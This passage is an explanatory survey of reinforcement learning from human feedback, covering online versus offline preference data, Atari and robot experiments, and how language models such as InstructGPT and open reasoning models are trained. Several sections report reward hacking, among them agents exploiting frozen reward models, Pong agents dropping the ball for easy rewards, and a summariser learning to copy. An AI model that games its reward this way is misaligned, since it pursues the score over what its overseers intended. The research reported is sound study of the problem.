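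The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold gain is closer to a guess. The experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so the claim extends the information-directed curve by a factor of five and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. Over that range, small errors in *b* have large effects on the predicted gain. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, the information-directed *b* has to be about 2.2 times the offline *b*. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230.

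*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, also found that choosing questions by uncertainty greatly reduced the number needed, but it kept the language model fixed while the reward model learned. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), however, found little or no benefit over random choice in online DPO, and its explanation is that a modern model's own responses are already rich enough to learn from. Both results may be right. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested only one selection strategy, which picked prompts by entropy and then pairs by the gap between their rewards, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it didn't test a 100-head ensemble.

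### Fresh responses and fresh judgements

"Online" can mean that raters judge the policy's latest responses, as at Anthropic. It can also mean that the policy keeps generating new responses and a fixed reward model, trained on old comparisons, scores them. Most experiments on online training have used a fixed reward model, including the one by Swamy and colleagues in step four. They show that new responses help, but provide little evidence about the value of collecting new human judgements.

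*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most careful of them. The researchers had an 11-billion-parameter model stand in for the human rater and relabel four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on those labels. The online policy trained on its own new responses, as judged by a smaller preference model trained on the same labels. Both policies used the same loss, and the researchers compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

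Online training did better than offline training on all four datasets, and the gap was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two. The researchers had tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so tuning doesn't explain the result.

They then checked whether the online policy did better only because it had seen more varied data. They saved every comparison from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training in the original order reproduced the online run, as expected. Training on the same comparisons in random order lost most of the advantage, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where it worked nearly as well.

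Better responses didn't help either. When both responses in every pair came from the finished online policy, a policy trained offline on those pairs was only slightly better than the starting model. Offline data worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model itself. A policy seems to learn most from comparisons that include a response it is currently likely to write.

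Shuffling the order of the data a little didn't hurt performance, though heavier shuffling did. This is encouraging for anyone who can refresh the data only in rounds. The order also mattered less with a simpler loss that only imitated the winning response. The models were small even for 2024. Most tests used policies of 770 million parameters, and enlarging the policy to 11 billion narrowed the gap only slowly.

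The study also found that the fixed preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data the model had learned from. New responses therefore help only while the old judgements still apply to them.

Later theory supports the advantage of online training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large enough batches, each update produces a policy whose own responses are more informative about the best policy. The policy therefore learns more from the next batch, and its error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A learner restricted to responses from the starting policy improves more slowly. The proof assumes a simplified policy and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the paper's experiments were consistent with the result.

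### Cases where online training did worse

Training on a model's own responses doesn't always work better. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO in two rounds. In each round the responses came either from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset, or from the model itself, and the same AI judge labelled both. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length.

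| Training | Llama 3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Existing responses | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Existing, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama gained three times as much from training on its own responses as on existing ones, and two rounds on its own responses raised its score to 44.5. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from existing ones in the first round, but four times as much in the second. Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own responses, whether in the first round or after a round on existing ones.

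Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model that doesn't yet write well needs varied examples from elsewhere, because it learns little from a comparison of two of its own poor answers. Once it writes reasonably well, its own responses become the better training data. This fits the results for Llama and Zephyr, and Phi-2 may never have reached the second stage. It also agrees with the point in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that online methods can learn only from what the model produces.

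In *CroCo* (2026), which trains models across languages, offline DPO improved by about 0.6 over its baseline within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper attributes the online result to a feedback loop in which the policy kept finding and exploiting the biases of the reward model that scored its new responses. Like the Pong agent, this policy kept changing while its reward model did not. Collecting new judgements might have fixed the problem, but the experiment didn't include any.

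### Why many teams still collect offline

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues wrote that most RLHF pipelines were still offline. Their own experiments showed steady gains from repeated rounds. With plain DPO, the win rate on held-out prompts rose from 62.4% after one round to 66.6% after two and 72.5% after three. They didn't include an offline run with the same amount of data and training, so the results don't show whether repeated rounds work better than offline training.

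The obvious obstacle is the time people take to answer. The DeepMind online regimes pause for answers after every 64 prompts. If human raters took an hour to return each batch, 20,000 choices would take about 13 days of waiting, and 200,000 about 130 days. A simulator or an AI judge removes the wait but replaces people's judgement with a model's. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, calls repeated collection effective but expensive and time-consuming.

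Periodic collection requires fewer waits but more computing, because every round trains new models on all the data so far. With the DeepMind interval of 400 batches, 200,000 choices take about eight rounds. If the computing for each round grows in proportion to the amount of data, the total is (1 + 2 + … + 8)/8 = 4.5 times that of training once on all the data. Halving the interval would nearly double the total.

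Offline training is also simpler, especially with DPO, and the DeepMind team found that online methods can collapse. A fixed dataset can be checked, published and reused, and it lets researchers change one part of the method while holding the data constant. Bai's team did most of its experiments on the fixed part of its data while the weekly collection continued.

How best to divide the effort is still an open question. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which ran two rounds of collection and retraining with agents that built towers in a virtual world, called for more research on how to interleave training with human interaction. For a team that can run only a few rounds, the evidence favours starting with varied existing comparisons and using the rest of the labelling budget on the policy's own recent responses. Tang and colleagues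 similarly note that an offline algorithm effectively becomes an online one if somebody keeps updating its data.

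## What the loop achieved in simulated robots, games and real robots

The loop is easiest to test on a task that already has a score. Researchers can hide the score from the agent, train it on comparisons, and then use the score to measure how much it learned. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues did this with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the score itself.

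### Hiding the goal

An agent that never receives a reward can still pick up hints about its goal from the score displayed in Atari games, so the researchers blacked out the score. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a driving game.

The end of a run can be a less obvious hint about the reward. In the standard versions of some robot tasks, a run stops when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad. The researchers let the runs continue and put a penalty for falling into the hidden reward, so the agent had to learn from comparisons that falling was bad. Atari games still restarted when the player ran out of lives, but the agent got no signal that a life or a game had ended.

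To find out how much human error mattered, the researchers repeated the experiments with a program in place of the human raters. The program selected the clip with the higher true reward and recorded a tie when the rewards were equal.

### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making legged robots run. On all eight, the method nearly matched training on the true reward with 700 comparisons, which take a person less than an hour, although progress was less steady. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than the program's. At worst, 700 human answers were as useful as 350 from the program.

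With 1,400 answers from the program, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though the answers contained no information beyond that reward. The researchers suggested that the reward model assigns some reward to any behaviour that usually leads to success, so the policy gets useful feedback sooner. Changing a reward to make learning easier is called reward shaping.

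On the Ant, a four-legged robot, training on human answers worked clearly better than training on the program's. The instructions had asked contractors to prioritize standing upright, then moving quickly to the right. The true reward also included a simple hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The advantage therefore came at least partly from the researchers' choice of instructions, and a program with the same priorities might have done as well.

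### Seven Atari games

With 3,300 answers from the program, Atari policies matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert they eventually came close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up.

On most games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 5,500 answers from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 of the program's answers. Contractors made mistakes, and several people with different standards might label the same run.

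Qbert was the clearest failure. In this game, the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. The policy trained on human answers never finished the first level. The one trained on the program's answers played much better, so the reward model could learn the game from comparisons. This supports the researchers' suspicion that people found the short clips hard to judge.

In Enduro, by contrast, the policy trained on the contractors' answers beat the one that the same algorithm produced from the true reward. It did about as well as deep Q-learning (DQN), a different algorithm that copes better with this game. A driver in Enduro has to pass other cars, which an agent acting at random hardly ever manages, so neither the true reward nor answers based on it offered much guidance at first. The contractors, however, tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car.

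### Behaviours with no score

The researchers also taught three behaviours of their own choosing. One was the backflip, which the robot learned to land upright and repeat. The Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, which took under an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It stayed almost exactly even with them for much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted this.

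The researchers saw little to gain from cutting the number of comparisons much further, because an Atari run's day of computing already cost about as much as the human answers.

There is less evidence for the results with human answers than for those with the program's answers. The researchers averaged five runs per robot task and three per Atari game with the program, but did only one run per task with people. Reinforcement learning can vary a lot between runs, so the wins on the Ant and Enduro could partly be luck. One of the researchers also rated the clips for two of the robot tasks. The researchers rated all three new behaviours themselves, and the evidence that these succeeded is a set of videos.

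### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons are of little use if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player has to make a long series of precise moves before scoring. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed this problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by recording an expert game tester playing nine games, with three to nine recordings of each.

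The policy first imitated the recordings and then went through the usual loop, with a version of DQN as the reinforcement-learning algorithm. The expert's moves stayed in the policy's training data throughout. In some runs, the system also made comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

The table shows average scores from runs with 6,800 answers from a program plus the automatic comparisons. The last column gives the scores of the same algorithm with the same recordings and the true reward.

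| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues reported that their system beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games with only about 1,000 comparisons. With more comparisons, it did so in every game except Private Eye, where the comparisons made performance much worse unless the system added the automatic ones.

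They also reported superhuman play on Pong and Enduro, but the human expert averaged −8 on Pong, a losing score, and played Enduro relatively poorly. The expert stayed well ahead on six of the other games.

Demonstrations helped most where exploration was hard. Without them, the agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Using a fifth of the demonstrations, typically just one, improved performance significantly, and demonstrations usually halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They hurt performance on Enduro, where the agent easily beat the expert. With no demonstrations and only comparisons generated by a program, DQN scored about 1,600 on Enduro, while the 2017 algorithm had scored 0 with similar feedback. The difference suggests that the main obstacle in 2017 was exploration, not the learned reward.

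The Seaquest score reflects the agent's failure to learn that the player's submarine has to surface for air. Because the researchers had hidden the endings of games, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the agent more than made up for it with the extra time it had for shooting. The reward model also undervalued rescuing divers compared with shooting enemies, because comparisons don't record how much better one clip is than another.

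### Misleading answers and frozen rewards

Ibarz and colleagues also ran the nine games with contractors as raters. Compared with the program's answers, the contractors' answers led to better play on Beamrider, similar play on most games, and clearly worse play on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

The shaping that had helped the Ant partly caused these problems. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors marked down deaths, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more learned reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

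Contractors also gave wrong answers 5–10% of the time. To measure the effect, the researchers made the program answer wrongly at various rates. Errors at the contractors' rate had little effect on most games but significantly hurt performance on Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are so rare in that game that most pairs of clips are ties, which leaves few informative answers to outweigh the wrong ones.

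In another test, the researchers stopped updating reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. This never significantly improved the results, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it made the results much worse, because as training went on the agents found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed.

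The learned rewards were often roughly right over 1,000 steps but less accurate over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a model rewards approaching a key instead of picking it up, an agent could collect the reward repeatedly by walking back and forth. When raters kept comparing clips during training, they saw such tricks and marked them down. Performance still dipped temporarily in some of those runs, but the researchers found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models.

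### Backflips from 50 comparisons

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, reduced the number of comparisons on simulated robots with two main changes. In the first, the agent explored by itself before anyone compared its behaviour. Its reward in this phase was

log ‖*s* − *s*ₖ‖

where *s* is the current state and *s*ₖ is the *k*-th most similar state among those it had already visited. The reward is higher for states unlike earlier ones, so the first clips that raters saw were varied enough to be worth comparing.

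The second change let the agent learn from all its past experience instead of only the latest. The system rescored this experience whenever the reward model changed.

With a program answering 1,400 comparisons in place of a person, Lee and colleagues' method performed as well on three running and walking tasks as training with the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did worse than the same method trained with the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. Lee and colleagues then rated clips themselves and taught a backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in the 2017 work. They didn't test whether the two backflips were equally good.

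A simulated walker trained on its benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both legs.

### Physical robots

A simulator can produce 70 hours of practice quickly and cheaply, but a physical robot has to practise in real time. The robot's time can cost more than the rater's, and algorithms that need millions of steps become impractical.

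Most research on preferences in robotics also replaces human raters with a program that knows the true reward, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). Such a program may not judge clips as people do. In a user study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true total reward displayed above each one. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

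*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the stronger tests with human raters and a real robot arm. The researchers had found that a single overall judgement is hard to give for a long task. For example, a robot putting toast on a plate might use its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Raters therefore compared two attempts separately on qualities such as speed, hygiene and placement. For the toast task, raters chose the qualities themselves and used 41 different labels.

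The reward model is a vision-language model that scores a video on a named quality. The policy learned from both good and bad attempts, each labelled with its scores, and at test time the researchers asked it for high scores. Raters compared between 239 and 325 pairs of attempts per task. For the version with a single overall judgement, they compared between 800 and 1,625 pairs, so that the number of answers was close to the main method's. The table shows success rates in per cent, from 20 attempts per method on each task.

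| Task | Imitation | Imitation plus successful attempts | Overall comparisons | Separate qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68 | 65 | 77 | 94 |
| Plating toast | 15 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Folding shorts | 10 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 33 | 29 | 19 | 81 |
| Average | 31 | 37 | 34 | 75 |

Overall comparisons did hardly better than imitation on average, while comparisons on separate qualities roughly doubled the success rate. The bowl task favours the new method, because the target changes between attempts and a single overall score can't specify it. The gap is still large without that task, with averages of 73% for separate qualities, 40% for imitation plus successful attempts, and 39% for overall comparisons. Members of the research team gave the preferences, so it is unclear whether other people would get the same results.

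In a simulated task, Torne and colleagues also found that a policy could combine qualities that never appeared together in its demonstrations. The demonstrations included fast placement of a nut on the left peg but only slow placement on the right. When instructed to place the nut quickly on the right peg, the policy did so faster than any demonstration had placed it there.

Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, used only 100 human comparisons to improve a humanoid robot. The robot ran a Google model that outsiders can fine-tune on examples but can't inspect. The procedure had four stages:

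1. An expert compared 100 pairs of attempts, and GPT-5.5 wrote 12 alternative sets of moment-by-moment scores for each attempt.
2. The researchers kept the sets whose totals agreed best with the expert's answers and trained a reward model on them.
3. The reward model scored new attempts. The researchers marked a short stretch of movement as good if it scored in the top 30% of stretches that began in similar-looking situations.
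4. They fine-tuned the robot's model on all the marked stretches and then asked it for good ones.

After two rounds, the real robot's success rate over 100 attempts per task rose from 93% to 100% for packing a box, from 70% to 98% for inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53% to 96% for passing a plate between hands. These gains are large, but it is unclear how much the human comparisons contributed. Every attempt had 12 sets of scores to choose from, which makes it easy to find some that agree with 100 answers, and much of the useful judgement may have come from GPT-5.5.

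*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that used five human comparisons for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. The method also inferred answers for thousands of unlabelled pairs. A reward model trained only on the human answers gave high scores to part of a failed attempt, which suggests that so few comparisons aren't enough by themselves.

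Some teams use other kinds of feedback instead of asking people for comparisons. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an operator took over when a robot arm was going wrong. The method treated the operator's action as preferred to the one the policy would have taken, so each intervention supplied a comparison with no extra work. The average success rate on five tasks was 82.5%, compared with 58% for an existing method that also used interventions.

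*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used scores to learn a reward for peeling fruit and vegetables. One expert rated the thickness of each half-second of peel and the quality of the whole strip, and a reward model learned from both ratings. Training the policy on this model raised success from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes. Each figure comes from only five attempts, so the apple result is a change from three successes to five, and the 95% confidence intervals for those two rates overlap.

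## How language models are trained with the loop

A language model can already write before the loop begins, so training mostly changes how likely it is to give each possible response.

### One prompt, one response, one score

With text, the prompt is the situation and the response is the rest of the trajectory. Each token is an action that the model chooses based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The reward model scores the response once, when it is complete. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on the response. Lambert notes that researchers sometimes call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because the whole response can be treated as one action followed by one reward.

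Developers usually set the discount factor to 1. With the 0.99 used for Atari, the score of a 200-token response would count for only 13% of its value at the first token, although the opening words may determine how good the response can be.

Models that use tools are more like players in a game, because their actions affect what they see next. A coding agent, for example, writes a command, a program runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there.

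### Why a supervised stage comes first

A newly pretrained model only continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. A rater could compare two such continuations, but neither answers the question. Policy training can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces.

Developers therefore begin by training the model on examples of good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the loss counts only the tokens of the response. This teaches the model to answer a question rather than continue the text with more questions. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the best datasets had as few as 10,000 examples written by people. Lambert now estimates that an excellent starting point needs around a million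 examples, and other language models write most of them.

### The summariser that learned to copy

The first major trial on a large pretrained language model mostly skipped this stage. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers at the data company Scale AI saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The reward model gave option *b* the probability

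*P*(*b*) = e^(*r_b*) / (e^(*r*₀) + e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂) + e^(*r*₃))

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 choices per task, labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices made little difference. Labellers also preferred the cheerful model 77% of the time to one trained on an automatic measure of positive sentiment, which the researchers had built from Amazon reviews. The labellers judged only the style, and the KL penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

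Summarising news articles and Reddit posts was harder, and the main models used 60,000 human choices for each. The table shows how often each version copied whole sentences from the source and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate.

| Training after pretraining | Copied, news | Copied, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 4% | 6 | 6 |
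| Supervised | 16% | 3% | 19 | 8 |
| Human choices | 98% | 71% | 29 | 26 |
| Supervised, then human choices | 30% | 6% | 20 | 11 |

Labellers preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They liked a program that copied the first three sentences even more. The researchers disagreed, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

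OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives two explanations for why labellers favoured summaries that copied sentences from the text. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. Copying is also quick to check, so a labeller in a hurry could pick whichever summary copied. The second is needed to explain why labellers preferred three opening sentences to a good human summary. When researchers and labellers chose among the same four Reddit summaries, they agreed 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

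Starting from a supervised model nearly eliminated copying in the Reddit summaries, but most of the summaries contained errors, and labellers preferred the copying model 80% of the time. The reward model had learned these labellers' preferences, so changing the starting point could not fix the problem.

A coding mistake during the project showed that the loop optimises whatever reward it is given, even a wrong one. The mistake reversed the sign of the reward, which on its own would usually have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the KL penalty, and the model continued to write fluently. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

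### Better instructions for the raters

A year later, a team with many of the same members returned to Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, which left time to check quality. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and monitored agreement throughout. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

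The team started from supervised models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Simple copying now did poorly with the raters, whereas labellers in the earlier project had preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97% of the time. The posts in the new dataset were more carefully filtered, but such a large reversal probably came mainly from what the raters had learned to look for.

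Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate all the summaries in its data, including the poor ones, while training with the loop can teach it to write better summaries than those in its data.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still. Its summaries were longer than those of a supervised model of the same size, which explained about a third of its advantage over that model. After the researchers corrected for length, raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained on news, although its summarisation training used only Reddit posts.

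### From summaries to general instructions

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier version of the model. They went into three datasets:

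- 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors, for supervised training;
- 33,000 prompts with rankings of several responses, for the reward model;
- 31,000 prompts without human labels, for reinforcement learning.

Each ranking covered four to nine responses and gave 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts produced between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total. The loss averaged over the pairs from each prompt, so that a ranking of four responses counted as much as a ranking of nine.

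Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers called this an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text, which worked better than strengthening the KL penalty.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that encouraged it to follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its scores on tests of social bias didn't improve.

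The comparison between the small and large models tests the whole procedure, including the supervised stage, against a model trained only to continue text. Supervised training alone accounted for part of the gain, since labellers ranked the supervised models between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Contractors who had provided none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT, so the preference was not limited to the people who had supplied that data.

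For the largest model, the supervised and reinforcement-learning stages together took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later in 2022, it said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection.

### AI judges guided by principles

The most expensive part of the InstructGPT recipe was human labor. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a comparison made by a person costs at least $1 and sometimes more than $10, while a comparison made by a strong language model costs less than a cent. At those prices, the 64,832 summary comparisons would cost at least about $65,000 from people and less than $650 from an AI judge.

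He describes human data as noisy but relatively unbiased, and AI data as consistent but biased. An AI judge is easy to work with because it is consistent, but it also repeats the same mistakes, which a policy can learn to exploit. For example, researchers have found that language models tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first documented large-scale use of AI-written data in RLHF. People first write a list of principles as questions, such as "Is the answer truthful?" The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one principle, and rewrites it, sometimes repeating the last two steps with different principles. The final version becomes supervised training data.

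In the second half, an AI judge replaces the human in step two. It compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle. As before, these choices train a reward model, which is then used for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic also uses a variant of the loop to shape its Claude models' personality. Amanda Askell, who leads that work, has said that researchers describe a trait, and the model then writes relevant prompts, responds to them, and ranks the responses by how well they show the trait. The model's rankings replace human comparisons, although people still choose the traits.

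### Rubrics for individual prompts

A general principle gives little guidance on what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. One of Lambert's example prompts is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its rubric requires clear, engaging writing and exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period.

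An AI judge checks each criterion, and the results are combined into a reward. In an invented example, stating the key fact adds 5 points, explaining the reasoning adds 3, and making a common mistake subtracts 2. A response that states the fact, skips the explanation and makes the mistake gets 3 of the 8 available points, for a reward of 0.375.

Rubrics replace both the comparisons and the learned reward model. A judge scores each response individually against a list of criteria. Raters find it hard to score individual responses consistently, but narrow criteria make the judge's task easier. Training on rubrics has improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, and developers also use it for research reports and other long texts. A language model usually writes the rubric too, so the criteria it chooses help determine the reward.

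### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks can be scored by a program, without a judge. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, the program can extract the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, it can run unit tests and give the reward only if all of them pass, or give partial credit if some do. The Allen Institute for AI named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024, when it released the open model Tülu 3. OpenAI's o1, released shortly before, and DeepSeek's R1, released shortly after, made this kind of training central to models that reason at length before answering.

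This training can go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. The problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model, because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. If a model makes eight independent attempts at a problem, the chance that they are all right or all wrong is under 1% when it solves the problem half the time, 17% when it solves it a fifth of the time, and 85% when it solves it one time in fifty. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

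Several also add small rewards for putting the reasoning in the required format or for not switching languages partway through. The original loop was meant to replace hand-written rewards like these, but they work here because the requirements are easy to state.

The table shows where the reward typically comes from, based on Lambert's account. Developers often combine these sources, and practice varies between laboratories.

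| Task | Typical source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer | A program compares the answers |
| Programming | A program runs tests |
| Exact instructions, such as starting every sentence with "g" | A program checks the rule |
| Scientific explanations and research reports | An AI judge with a rubric |
| Harmlessness and personality | An AI judge with written principles |
| Helpfulness and tone in conversation | Human comparisons, AI judges or both |

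Human comparisons remain most valuable where judgement is difficult or where a company wants close control over its product. Lambert reports that academic studies often find AI comparisons about as good, yet leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Some studies favour having people label the hardest cases and AI judges label the rest. NVIDIA has mixed human comparisons from Scale AI with AI feedback for several of its Nemotron models. Nobody has established exactly which tasks benefit most from human judgement.

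### How open models use the four steps

Three documented recipes show how much practice has changed since InstructGPT: Tülu 3 (late 2024), DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (December 2025). For MiMo-V2-Flash, the table shows only the final stage, which it introduced and other developers have since adopted.

| Step | Tülu 3 | DeepSeek R1 | MiMo-V2-Flash, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
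| Sampling | Pairs of responses, then answers to problems | Several answers to each reasoning problem, later general requests too | The model's own responses |
| Judging | About a million preference pairs, then automatic checks on about 10,000 prompts | Automatic checks for reasoning, preferences for general requests | Specialist models assess every token |
| Reward model | None | Only for general requests | None; the specialists' probabilities take its place |
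| Policy training | Direct preference optimisation, then PPO | Two rounds of reinforcement learning | Training to match the specialists |

All three also have a supervised stage. For Tülu 3, this stage used about a million examples, mainly from other models. DeepSeek began training R1 on more than 100,000 samples of reasoning from an earlier model, R1-Zero. After the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model write many more responses, kept about 800,000 good ones, and used them for another round of supervised training. About three quarters of these answered reasoning problems, and the rest answered general requests. Only the final round of reinforcement learning used reward models trained on preferences.

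Xiaomi first gave one model general supervised training, then trained separate specialists from it for different domains, each with further examples and extensive reinforcement learning. The final stage, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, merges their skills into a single model. That model writes a response, and the specialist for the domain works out how likely it would have been to write each token. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.1, then

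log(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.6

so training makes the token less likely. The model gets feedback on every token instead of a single score for the whole response.

Later models apply the same idea differently. Kimi K3 merges nine specialists. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each merge more than ten, and Nemotron 3 Ultra does so over two consecutive stages. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before its distillation. Lambert sees no standard recipe in 2026, and many developers don't use this kind of distillation.

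Reinforcement learning also takes far more computing than it once did. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours for R1's reinforcement learning, equal to about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain the underlying model. In late 2025, the Allen Institute trained a much smaller model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, by reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 200 GPUs, a similar total.

### What laboratories don't disclose

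OpenAI and Anthropic train their models in many rounds but have not published the full details. Companies that release a model's weights often don't release its training data. Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025, and only ten came with all or most of their data. Even detailed reports leave things out, such as how many specialists Xiaomi merged.

The leading laboratories publish very little about their human comparisons. OpenAI published its instructions to InstructGPT's labellers, but outsiders don't know what today's raters are told. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave, but not how those aims become labelling instructions or how much effort goes into making a model follow them. When a model behaves badly, outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether its raters preferred that behaviour, its AI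 judge did, or the training failed for some other reason.

### Whether the method helped with safety

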